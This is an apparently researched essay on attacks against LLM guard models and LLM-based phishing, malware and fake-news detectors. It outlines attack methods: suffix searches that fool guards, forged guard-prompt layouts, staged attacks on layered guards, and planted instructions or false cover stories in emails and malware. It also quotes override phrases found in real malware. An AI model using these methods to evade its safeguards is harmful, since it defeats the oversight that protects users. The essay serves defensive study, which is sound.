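The simple 2023 question worked surprisingly well. In *PRP* (2024), Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to a Mistral model with little safety training, which complied with 99% of them. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 checked the replies using that question, 8% of the requests succeeded. The rate was 13% with GPT-3.5 as the checker and 4% with Gemini Pro. It was 48% with Llama Guard, which Meta had trained for the purpose.

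It is also much smaller than that Llama 2 model, but size is not the whole explanation. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) gave the general-purpose model Gemma 2 a policy and a few examples, and it outperformed ShieldGemma, which Google made by further training the same base model.

### Why a guard may share the model's weaknesses

The argument against guards is that they share the weaknesses of the models they protect. A guard is the same kind of network as the main model and reads the same text, and the same search methods work on it. GCG, the suffix search of Zou and colleagues, looks for tokens that make the main model more likely to say "Sure". An attacker can use the same method to find tokens that make a guard more likely to say "No, this is not harmful". The guard may even be the easier target, because the attacker needs only one word from it, whereas the main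 model has to produce a whole useful answer.

Guards are usually smaller than the models they protect, since a large guard would add cost and delay. A small guard may fail on text that the main model can interpret correctly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, WildGuard let through 81% of a multilingual set of harmful requests, and Llama Guard let through 95%.

The reply to this argument is that a single message has to get past the guard and still make the main model write something useful to the attacker. Disguising a request so that the guard misses it may also stop the main model from understanding it. In those multilingual tests, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the requests even without a guard, so most of the guard's mistakes did no damage.

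A guard on the output is harder to attack because the attacker cannot write to it directly and has to get the main model to produce text that misleads it. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues hid the user's prompt from their output guard, so that a jailbreak in the prompt could not reach it. The attacker also may not see the guard's verdict, and if a block looks the same as an ordinary refusal, he cannot tell which model stopped him or what to change.

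How much protection this gives depends on whether the two tasks conflict. A string that fools the guard may have little effect on the main model, and the attacker can then develop it separately and add it to a jailbreak that already works.

### What two layers add

Suppose that a guard misses 5% of harmful messages and the model behind it complies with 10%. An attack succeeds only if both fail. Writing $G$ for a miss by the guard and $M$ for compliance by the model,

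$$P(G \cap M) = P(G)\,P(M \mid G)$$

If the failures are independent, $P(M \mid G)$ is still 10%, and the attack succeeds in $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5\%$ of cases. If the model complies with every message that the guard misses, the attack succeeds in 5% of cases, and the model's own refusals add no protection.

In practice, a model and its guard tend to fail on the same prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 complied with 13% of the GCG prompts, and Llama Guard let through 38%. If these failures were independent, attacks would have succeeded $0.13 \times 0.38 = 4.9\%$ of the time with the guard in place, but they succeeded 10% of the time. Llama Guard therefore missed about three-quarters of the prompts that worked on Llama 3. Perhaps some requests were mild enough that neither model treated them as clearly harmful.

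An attacker who optimises against both layers can exceed both the 0.5% and the 5% success rates. The 5% and 10% failure rates are averages over a particular set of messages, and the attacker will look for different ones. If he finds a string that gets 80% of messages past the guard and a jailbreak that works on the model 70% of the time, and neither interferes with the other, he succeeds in 56% of cases, even though the layers still fail independently.

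### Attacks on the guard and the model together

In February 2024 Mangaokar and colleagues showed that an attacker can attack an output guard through the model it checks. They searched for a short string that made the guard judge any text after it harmless. They then put examples in the prompt that led that model to start its reply with the string.

In one test, GPT-3.5 guarded Llama 2 against PAP, an existing attack that paraphrases requests persuasively. PAP succeeded 66% of the time without the guard and never with it. Adding a string that the researchers had found on small open models, without access to GPT-3.5, raised the success rate to 80%. When Llama Guard checked the replies of the Mistral model with little safety training, a string found using Llama Guard's weights raised the success rate from 48% to 91%.

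These figures probably overstate how much useful material an attacker would get, because the researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as harmful. The main model also has to copy the string correctly. Longer strings fooled the guard more often, but the main model copied them less reliably, and the best length was about 15 to 20 tokens.

The attack still depended on the main model complying with the request. Llama 2 had refused every request with a GCG suffix even without a guard, and strings that fooled the guard raised the success rate on those requests to at most 2%. A guard on the input might have stopped the attack, since the prompts looked unusual.

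McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, therefore protected Qwen3-14B, an open-weight chat model, with two copies of the prompted Gemma 2 guard, one checking its input and the other its output. They set the thresholds so that the system refused 15% of harmless queries, more than most operators could accept. The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a set of requests to which any real answer would contain seriously dangerous information. PAP, best-of-N and a third existing attack all had a 0% success rate.

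The researchers then attacked the layers one at a time. They used PAP to rephrase each request for the main model and searched for a string that would get the rephrased request past the input guard. Then they searched for a second string that the main model would repeat in its answer, to get the answer past the output guard. The best version succeeded on 71% of the requests, with up to 40 rephrasings of each. Developing the attack took 507 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Renting one for that long probably costs one or two thousand dollars.

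This attack required the attacker to know which layer had blocked each attempt. To test an attack that didn't need that information, the researchers developed the strings on a substitute system with different guards and then tried them on the real one. This took only 15 hours of computing and succeeded on 33% of requests. However, to save time, they chose the best strings by testing them on the real system's individual guards. An outsider could test them only on the complete system, which would take more queries and might attract attention.

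The results also support part of the reply. PAP was less effective against the unprotected model when the strings were added, because the strings sometimes distracted the model from the request. Guards can therefore reduce an attacker's success even when they fail to stop the attack.

An operator can make a staged attack harder by giving every refusal the same form, whichever layer caused it. The delay before a refusal can also reveal which layer caused it, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend running every query through all the layers, even after one has flagged it. At the time of the study, Claude Opus 4's API showed which layer had blocked a query, and an attacker could infer this for GPT-5. The team found vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking the layers separately.

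They also advise developers not to release a guard or a closely related model, since an attacker could practise on the released model. Another precaution is to have the guard check the answer as the main model writes it. The transferred attack relied on a string that came after the harmful text, so the guard would process the harmful text first.

### Making the guard judge the wrong text

Guards are vulnerable to prompt injection because, like other language models, they receive the policy and the untrusted text as one sequence of tokens. Kanwat studied attacks that imitate the layout of the guard's prompt. After the harmful request, the attacker adds what looks like a second safety question, followed by a harmless text. The guard then tends to judge the harmless text instead of the request, and the software passes the whole message on.

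This attack worked every time on 75 harmful requests that Shieldstral normally flagged. Neither an instruction to disregard the request nor filler of similar length ever worked. In a separate test, the attack failed on all 39 requests when the added text was itself harmful. The guard apparently still judged harm correctly, but it was judging the added text instead of the request.

Kanwat then tried 52 versions of the attack on five guards, counting only the harmful texts that each guard had flagged without the attack. The table shows the percentage of these texts that got through. The last column gives the best result when a harmful text replaced the harmless one.

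| Guard | Best version | Version chosen before the test | Instructions only | Harmful text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 99 | 72 | 7 | 14 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 100 | 100 | 3 | 11 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 100 | 74 | 20 | 84 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 93 | 82 | 1 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 100 | 72 | 6 | 9 |

The explanation does not fit ShieldGemma, since a harmful addition worked on it almost as well as a harmless one. The additions seem to have disrupted its judgements more generally. The attack also worked on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, even though that model receives its policy in the system prompt, separately from the user's message, and OpenAI trained it to give the system prompt priority.

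Retraining Shieldstral to score a whole text at least as high as its most harmful part reduced the success rate of new versions of the attack from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. Kanwat then let a search program adjust the attack using the retrained guard's score, with up to 300 checks per request, and the program got 47 of 50 requests past the guard. In 34 of those cases, it had moved the forged text in front of the request, where it rarely appeared in the training examples. For 26 of the 47, ordinary harmless text that didn't imitate the prompt also worked, so even a perfect fix for the forgery would have left the guard vulnerable.

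Kanwat measured only whether the guard approved the text, not what the main model did with it. The harmful request reaches the main model in its original wording, and a well-trained model may still refuse it. The attack is more serious where the guard is the last check, such as when it approves the actions of an AI agent.

### Guards compared under an adaptive attack

In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared four guards with their own defence, LADE. They first used ordinary GCG suffixes, which are not optimised to evade the guard. They then searched for suffixes that would both lower the guard's score and make Llama 3 begin a harmful reply. The attacker had full access to both models. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each defence caught.

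| Defence | Ordinary suffix | Adaptive suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61.3 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 99.7 | 22 |
| LADE | 100 | 48 |

An ordinary adversarial suffix leaves the request readable, so a guard that the attacker did not target can still recognise it. WildGuard caught nearly all prompts with these suffixes, but it caught only 11 of 50 when the search for a suffix also targeted WildGuard.

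The paper describes both columns as results on 50 prompts, but a result out of 50 cannot be 99.7%. The ordinary column's figures match an earlier table and would be consistent with a set of 300 prompts. The two columns may use different prompts, though that is very unlikely to explain a fall from 99.7% to 22%. Both columns measure only detection, so a prompt that evaded the guard did not necessarily get a harmful answer.

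LADE uses the main model itself to detect harmful prompts, rather than a separate guard. It looks at the probabilities that the model gives to 500 possible first tokens of its reply, and blocks the prompt if the pattern is close to the patterns for known harmful requests. Lee and colleagues think LADE did better because an attacker has to change those probabilities and still get a harmful answer from the same model, whereas a separate guard can be fooled more independently of the main model.

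LADE still missed more than half of the adaptive prompts. The researchers then expanded LADE with examples of prompts that had evaded it and repeated the attack against the new version. The expanded version caught 48% of the resulting prompts and the original caught 24%, so LADE's detection rate depends heavily on the attack.

Guards also miss jailbreaks that are written in ordinary prose and not designed to evade them. WildGuard caught 55% of prompts from PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request. Llama Guard 4 caught 30% and LADE caught 78%.

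### A detector broken and rebuilt

JBShield is another defence that takes its signal from the main model, in this case from the model's internal values. It measures how strongly a prompt activates two learned patterns, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks, and flags the prompt only if both measurements exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported a 0% success rate on Llama 3 for GCG attacks, including some that targeted the two patterns.

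Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, realised that an attacker has to reduce only one of the two measurements. They searched for suffixes that suppressed the model's tendency to refuse and hid the harmful content from the detector, while leaving the jailbreak pattern fully active. In the strongest setting, the search produced suffixes for 88 of 100 requests, and 53% of these (about 47) evaded the detector and got a harmful answer. The full version of JBShield, which also changes the model's internal values to bring back refusals, reduced the success rate to 31% of the 88.

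Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures the model's tendency to refuse at each of the last five tokens of the prompt, in three layers. It flags a prompt if these 15 numbers look unlike those of both ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts. RTV can let a plain harmful request through, but the model would normally refuse it anyway.

RTV detected all 164 of the suffix prompts that Derya and Sunar had made to attack JBShield. They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked, and succeeded on only 7% of requests, using 13 times as many search steps. They attribute the low success rate to a conflict between the attacker's aims, because suppressing refusal moves the internal values away from those of a harmless prompt, which RTV can detect.

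This is good evidence for the reply to the inheritance argument, though it comes from a single model and from the defence's own designers. The average search used 515 of the 600 steps allowed, so an attacker allowed more steps might do better. RTV also flagged only 58% of PAIR's prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield.

### What SelfGrader has withstood

SelfGrader, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, has a model grade each prompt on a scale from 0 to 100. By default the main model does its own grading, in a separate prompt that contains the policy and some graded examples. The software does not use the number that the model would write. It takes the average of all possible grades, weighted by their probabilities:

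$$s = \sum_{v=0}^{100} v\,p(v)$$

The model grades each prompt once for how malicious it is, giving $s^{+}$, and once for how benign it is, giving $s^{-}$. The final score is

$$\frac{s^{+} + (100 - s^{-})}{2}$$

and the software blocks anything above 50. Using both grades matters because the model is too suspicious when asked only about malice. With that question alone, SelfGrader blocked 29% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.9% when it used both.

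Across six kinds of jailbreak, SelfGrader let through an average of 2.5% of the attack prompts. WildGuard let through 39% of the same prompts and Llama Guard 70%. SelfGrader cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 10% without a guard to 0.1%. Because few attacks succeeded even without a guard, the share of prompts that each guard let through is the more informative comparison. SelfGrader did worst on multilingual requests, where it missed 12%.

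The six kinds of attack included jailbreaks collected from the internet, GCG suffixes, requests split into harmless-looking pieces, and conversations that gradually approached a forbidden subject. The researchers also tried adaptive attacks, including one that used random search to find suffixes that would make the guard approve the prompt. None of these attacks got past SelfGrader, while 47% got past Llama Guard. Other tests used TAP and similar methods, in which a language model revises its prompts in response to feedback.

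The list of attacks does not include a gradient search against SelfGrader's own score, the kind of attack that reduced WildGuard's detection rate to 22%. SelfGrader should be vulnerable to this in principle, because its score is a smooth function of token probabilities and anyone with the weights can calculate how each token affects it. It does better than the older guards on the same attacks, but JBShield's developers had also reported a 0% success rate against adaptive attacks before other researchers tried to break it.

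## Chat models as detectors of phishing, malware and false news

Phishing and malware detectors check emails and files because an adversary may have written them, whereas guard models check chat traffic that comes mostly from ordinary users.

The adversary can make the item look harmless while keeping it effective, for example by rewriting a clumsy phishing mail in good business English. The adversary can also add instructions for the detector. These are useless against a traditional spam filter, which counts suspicious words and cannot follow instructions.

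### Rewording a phishing mail

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested both methods on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. They first measured accuracy on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. They then had GPT-4o rewrite 200 phishing emails that all three models had classified correctly, using professional language but keeping every request. This produced 189 usable emails. They added six different planted instructions to each one, such as a note that a supervisor had ordered a "Safe Email" verdict. All figures are in per cent.

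| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered mails | 95 | 94 | 88 |
| Phishing missed after rewording | 4.2 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| Phishing missed after rewording, with a planted instruction | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Harmless English mails flagged | 10.0 | 2.4 | 24.1 |
| Harmless mails flagged in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi | 13.7 | 24.1 | 43.3 |

The models still caught at least 87% of the reworded phishing emails, even though these no longer had the bad grammar that the study's main prompt listed as a warning sign. A phishing email has to ask the reader to do something, and a chat model can often recognise that request however politely the sender phrases it.

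Conventional filters seem less robust than chat models. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reviews several earlier tests of them. In one, accuracy fell from 96% to 78% when ChatGPT had written the spam. In another, altered spam got past machine-learning classifiers more than 90% of the time. These tests used different emails and attacks, so it is plausible that chat models do better, but uncertain by how much. Retraining a small classifier on altered emails also helps. In one of the reviewed studies, it raised the F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, from 86.2% to 91.7%.

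Grok-3's perfect score against rewording is less impressive because the model also flagged 24% of harmless English mails, and a detector that flags so much is hard to evade. The test was fairly easy for all three models, because it used only mails they had already recognised and reworded each one once, whereas a real phisher could keep trying.

### Restyling a false news story

Chat models did much worse on restyled news. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested three language models, without giving them examples, on three collections of true and false stories. The most damaging of the four sets of restyled articles pushed every model's accuracy below 50% on every collection, worse than random guessing. On one collection, a LLaMA model scored about 37% on two of the sets and 59% on the other two.

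A model that reliably scores below chance must be getting something systematically backwards. The models probably treated a story's style as evidence of its truth, so they judged false stories in a sober style to be true and true stories in a lurid style to be false.

The difference from phishing may arise because a rewritten phishing email must still ask for a password or payment to work, whereas a rewritten false news story only needs to contain a false statement. A model that sees only the text and knows nothing about the event has to rely mostly on style, which rewriting can change. A detector that could look up the claims might do better, but it would also be exposed to web pages that an adversary might have written.

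### Instructions and data in one stream

Like any chat model, a detector reads its instructions and the suspicious item in one stream, so it may mistake text planted in the item for a command. Developers can put the item between tags, train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions, or search for known attack phrases. David C expects these measures to reduce the risk but not remove it, and is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction.

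David C compares the problem to a "confused deputy", a program with special authority that an outsider tricks into using that authority for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so operators should limit the damage it can do and should not use one where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Detectors have one advantage over other applications that read untrusted text. An honest sender has no reason to tell a mail scanner what to conclude, so an instruction to the scanner is evidence of an attack. The phishing results suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o used this evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 13% of the reworded mails (24 of 189), but only 3% of the mails with planted instructions (33 of 1,134). GPT-4o's miss rate fell from about 4% to about 1% (13 of 1,134). Planted instructions made the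 mails slightly harder for Grok-3 to catch.

Hasan and colleagues also added a simple command to 1,000 of the original phishing emails, telling the model to classify everything as safe. GPT-4o then missed 4.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 1.3% and Grok-3 missed 12.3%. These figures include emails that the models would have missed without the command, and Grok-3's is close to its ordinary error rate of 12%, so the command may have had very little effect.

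### False cover stories in malware

An attacker can offer the model an innocent explanation instead of giving it orders. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this on malware analysis, where software extracts text and other details from a file and a chat model judges them. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs. When the researchers added text with direct orders to these 35, Gemini called none of them harmless. They then added a false story presenting each program as part of a legitimate security product, leaving its code unchanged and all the suspicious details visible. The table shows the verdicts on the same 35 programs.

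| Model | Harmless | Suspicious or unknown | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

Gemini ignored the injected instructions but accepted the claim that the program was a security product, so a detector must do more than resist prompt injection in the narrow sense. The claim is hard to dismiss because legitimate security products do watch the keyboard, capture the screen and inspect other programs. Claude often noted that genuine products rarely contain text explaining away their own behaviour.

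The results for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the 35 programs based on Gemini's original verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine programs suspicious both with and without the story, so the story probably didn't cause all 25 of its milder verdicts.

For comparison, the researchers ran Windows Defender, a conventional antivirus program, on all 50 files. It detected 39 of the originals, more than Gemini did, and missed 10 of those after the change, a far smaller loss than Gemini's. The added material disturbed the file features that Defender checks, even though Defender doesn't interpret the story.

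The chat models did better on 40 malicious Linux programs. Many of these programs resembled the malware that takes over routers and cameras, so a story about security software fit them poorly. Gemini still called 16 harmless, but by the paper's figures GPT-5.5 Pro called 39 malicious and Claude 37. Defender detected none of the 40 even before the change, though it is mainly a Windows product.

Choi and colleagues tried warning Gemini that an attacker controls the text in a file and that any claims there about the file need checking. When they repeated the attack, Gemini gave a verdict of "harmless" 29 times out of 35 without the warning and 15 times with it. They tested the warning only on malicious files, so it might also make the model more likely to flag genuine security products. A better fix is to have ordinary software check what it can, such as whether the file carries the digital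 signature of the company it names, and give the model the result.

Some earlier work is more favourable to chat models. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which language models improved the detection of malicious code when combined with conventional code analysis or with records of what a program does when it runs. *Digital Camouflage* (2025) cites high accuracy on malware families the models had never seen. That would be an advantage over signatures, which match only malware that is already catalogued.

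Deleting all comments and other inactive text before the model reads a file would remove many planted messages, but also useful information. *ALIBI* (2026), a different paper with the same short title, studies detectors of security flaws in source code. It notes that natural-language text such as comments helps these detectors, but that attackers can also exploit it.

### Planted text in real malware

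Malware authors have been putting messages to AI analysers in their malware since at least January 2025. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a post for the security research group Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) traces the practice through 84 samples from four malware families. The earliest is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI systems that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. At least four other attackers copied the comment word for word into nine more scripts.

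Most of the public reports do not establish whether such text worked. An exception is Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), which describes a malware prototype called Skynet that contained an instruction to ignore previous instructions and reply that there was no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction.

Koi, a security company, found a similar message in a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package was presented as a code-checking tool but stole passwords and access keys from developers' machines. The message was an instruction to forget everything and treat the code as legitimate. Koi's detector looks for attempts to manipulate AI tools, and it flagged the package because of the message. Koi doesn't know whether the message had fooled any other scanner. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads,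 but these are weak evidence that the message worked, because npm had left the package online even after another project identified an older version as malicious in February 2024.

In June 2026, attackers hid a more elaborate message in 19 packages on PyPI, the equivalent library for Python. They used it to instruct any model reading the file to ignore the code below the message and report the package as clean, according to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*. The security company Socket still detected the packages.

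Other attackers try to stop the analysis altogether. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. One comment in the script is a request for help building a nuclear weapon, presumably so that a chat model will refuse to keep reading. Another package repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times to use up the amount of text a model can read at once. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a program for Apple computers that contains 38 fake system messages. These include warnings about expired access and a full disk, which might lead an AI agent to give up. SentinelLABS links the program to North Korea.

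A refusal helps the attacker only if the scanning software treats a missing verdict as a pass. Zscaler therefore advises operators to run further checks on any file that a model refuses to analyse. The malware then no longer gets through unseen, but the checks take up analysts' time, and an attacker could waste more of it by triggering refusals on purpose.

Conventional tools are immune to this kind of persuasion. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis which points out that pattern matching and rules about a program's behaviour still work on such files. But conventional tools can miss malware too. A month after someone uploaded the macOS.Gaslight file to VirusTotal, a site that runs files through many antivirus products, none of the site's static scanners detected it, and Apple's rule matched only that exact file.

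Fetterman reports that the best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is low for a dependable attack but quite good for a line of text that takes no effort to add. Fetterman also argues that such text is always detectable because it has to be readable. This is true of a blunt order to an AI system, but a cover story like those in Choi and colleagues' experiment resembles the text in legitimate software, and a scanner that flags every such text would raise many false alarms.

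### False alarms and rare attacks

Suppose that 1,000 of a million messages are phishing, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 950 phishing mails and also flags 9,990 harmless ones, which makes 10,940 alerts. Only 8.7% of them are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of messages that are phishing, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

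$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Because $\pi$ is so small, the result depends heavily on $f$. For even half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than one harmless message in a thousand. This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The detector in the example classifies about 99.0% of messages correctly, but a filter that never flags anything would classify about 99.9% correctly.

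If an attack cuts the detection rate to 50%, the detector finds 500 phishing mails and still flags 9,990 harmless ones. The number of alerts falls by only 4%, from 10,940 to 10,490, while the number of phishing mails that get through rises from 50 to 500. An operator who watches only the number of alerts might easily assume that fewer phishing mails had arrived.

Tests with a large share of phishing mails make detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. In Hasan and colleagues' set of 180 harmless and 20 phishing mails, Claude Sonnet 4 with a short prompt caught 16 of the phishing mails and wrongly flagged about 3 harmless ones, so 84% of its alerts were real (its precision). At the same rates, a million messages containing 1,000 phishing mails would produce 800 real alerts and about 16,650 false ones, a precision of under 5%. Three false alerts are too few to measure the rate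 well, but the true rate would have to be far lower for most alerts to be real. If the messages were in Bangla, Chinese or Hindi, where Claude flagged 24% of harmless messages on average, there would be about 241,000 false alerts.

### Advising an analyst and deciding alone

If the detector deletes whatever it flags, 9,990 harmless messages are lost in the example. If it sends flagged messages to an analyst instead, the analyst can save most of the harmless ones, but reading all 10,940 alerts at one minute each would take 182 hours. The analyst also never sees messages the detector doesn't flag, so this review can't catch the 50 missed phishing emails, or the 500 missed after an attack.

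An operator can reduce the damage from an attack by letting the model add alerts to those of a conventional filter but never cancel them. A planted message that fools the model then does not help the attacker get past that filter. However, the model's extra alerts lead to even more false alarms.

Many operators will want the opposite arrangement, in which the conventional filter raises the alerts and the chat model clears the false ones. If the model correctly cleared 95% of the 9,990 false alarms, about 500 would remain, and the analyst could read all the remaining alerts in a day or two. But attackers would then have a strong reason to target the model. If planted text caused it to clear 35% of the real alerts, about 330 phishing mails that the older filter had caught would reach their victims. An operator who chooses this arrangement should at least have someone check a random sample of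 the cleared messages, since the problem would not be visible in the alert count.

A model that only advises analysts can still mislead them. Analysts usually start with the most serious alerts, so a change from "malicious" to "suspicious" may delay the response by hours. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 Pro's stated confidence also fell, by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, for programs it still called malicious. Sending only low-confidence cases to a person is also risky. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* warns against using a model's confidence to decide how to handle text that someone may have restyled.

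An analyst who trusts the phishing detector with the more coherent explanations may be trusting the less accurate one. Kuikel (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, compared several language models after training them to detect phishing. The Llama models' explanations matched their verdicts more closely than the Wizard model's did, but Wizard's verdicts were more accurate.

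An attack can do more harm when the model can do more than label an item. Check Point Research describes malware analysts who connect chat models to their tools, sometimes with permission to run commands on the computer. A planted instruction could then make the model run the attacker's commands. David C recommends that while a model is reading someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person would have. By this rule, a model that reads mail from strangers can recommend quarantining a message, but ordinary software with fixed limits should do the quarantining.

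## Scale, longer reasoning and trained classifiers as ways to raise the cost of attack

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve published defences they attacked, but other methods have made chat models and their safeguards take considerably longer to break. Developers can train a model on attacks, let it reason for longer before it answers, or screen its traffic with classifiers trained on a written set of rules.

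### Larger models and training on attacks

Making a model larger does not reliably make it harder to fool. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models of 8 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. They used GCG to search for a separate ten-token suffix for each text. They counted only texts the model had classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes did not inflate the results.

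On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one about 50 times smaller. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against itself, worked much better. Its aim is to find weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even on the worst altered version of each text:

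$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} \ell\left(f_\theta(x'), y\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta(x')$ the model's output on an altered text $x'$, $\ell$ the loss, and $\mathcal{B}(x)$ the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the attacker's search and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for text, so developers run an attack program and train on the altered texts it finds.

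In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of the model and added 200 altered texts to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from this pool and some unaltered. Within five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

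This protection also worked against BEAST, a weaker attack that the models had not trained on. When the researchers moved the attack string to slightly before the end of the text, the larger models kept most of their protection, but the smaller ones lost much of theirs. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. An attacker may therefore be able to get around this training by moving the string, without needing a new search method.

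To compare what each side gains from spending more, Howe and colleagues measured how much computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On a logarithmic scale this rises roughly in a straight line with the computing spent on adversarial training, so approximately

$$A = kD^{s}$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computing, $D$ the defender's, and $k$ and $s$ are constants for a given model. The slope $s$ was below 1 for every model size in the study. If it were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

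But the slope doesn't show which side is ahead. In one spam test, the attacker used a millionth as much computing on each message as had been used to train the model, and succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original computing, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. If the original training had cost $1 million, the adversarial training would have cost $10 once, while each attack would cost $1 and usually fail. A suffix that worked on many messages would be much cheaper per message.

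Increasing model size also helped the defender more than the attacker. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues, but they did not train any model larger than 12 billion parameters on attacks.

Much of the computing in adversarial training goes into searching for attacks. Latent adversarial training makes the search easier by changing the model's internal values directly, instead of looking for tokens that would change them. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that the search still takes about two-thirds of the computing.

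They ran the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from some of its blocks, and trained only a small add-on instead of all the weights. This cut the computing per training step by 29.6% on average, so the same amount of computing allows about 42% more steps. If the slopes that Howe and colleagues found also applied here, 42% more training would increase the computing an attacker needs by less than 42%. Models trained this way were also somewhat less robust.

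Developers can train a guard model in the same way. To train one called DARWIN-Guard, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026, *DARWIN*) first built an attack program that collects ways of disguising a request, creates variations and combines up to three of them. With 200 disguises, about $200^3$, or eight million, sequences are possible. The program succeeded on more than 90% of harmful requests to GPT-5.5 and on nearly all of those it tried against a guard called YuFeng-XGuard.

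The researchers then trained DARWIN-Guard, a modified Qwen3Guard, on prompts that the program disguised until the guard misjudged them or the program ran out of attempts. They also disguised harmless prompts so that the guard would not learn to treat every strange format as an attack. DARWIN-Guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on nine benchmarks and passed nearly all the harmless prompts on six others.

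A new attack program may still defeat this kind of training. Qi and colleagues tested theirs on every model released by two earlier projects that had trained chat models in similar loops, and it succeeded more than 92% of the time against each one.

### Longer reasoning before an answer

A developer can also make a model harder to attack without knowing what the attack will be. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, used to reason before answering. They did not train the models on any of the attacks.

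In many of the tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. Some attacks filled the space with worked examples of the wrong answer. In others, a second model wrote the attack and revised it after each failure, up to 25 times.

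With the attacker's effort held fixed, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with web pages that contained planted instructions. In one recorded chain of reasoning, the model considered answering 42, then recognised that the instruction to do so was inside the part it had to ignore. These results are encouraging for detectors, but 25 attempts is far fewer than the 10,000 that Hughes and colleagues allowed.

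More reasoning did not help when the rule was vague. When the attacking model could rephrase harmful requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. For example, the target usually refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught. When asked how people had done this in the past, it gave a general description, which the automatic judge counted as a successful attack. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many such answers did not break OpenAI's policies. If so, the test is weak evidence about robustness in either direction, but an operator with a vague policy would face the same problem.

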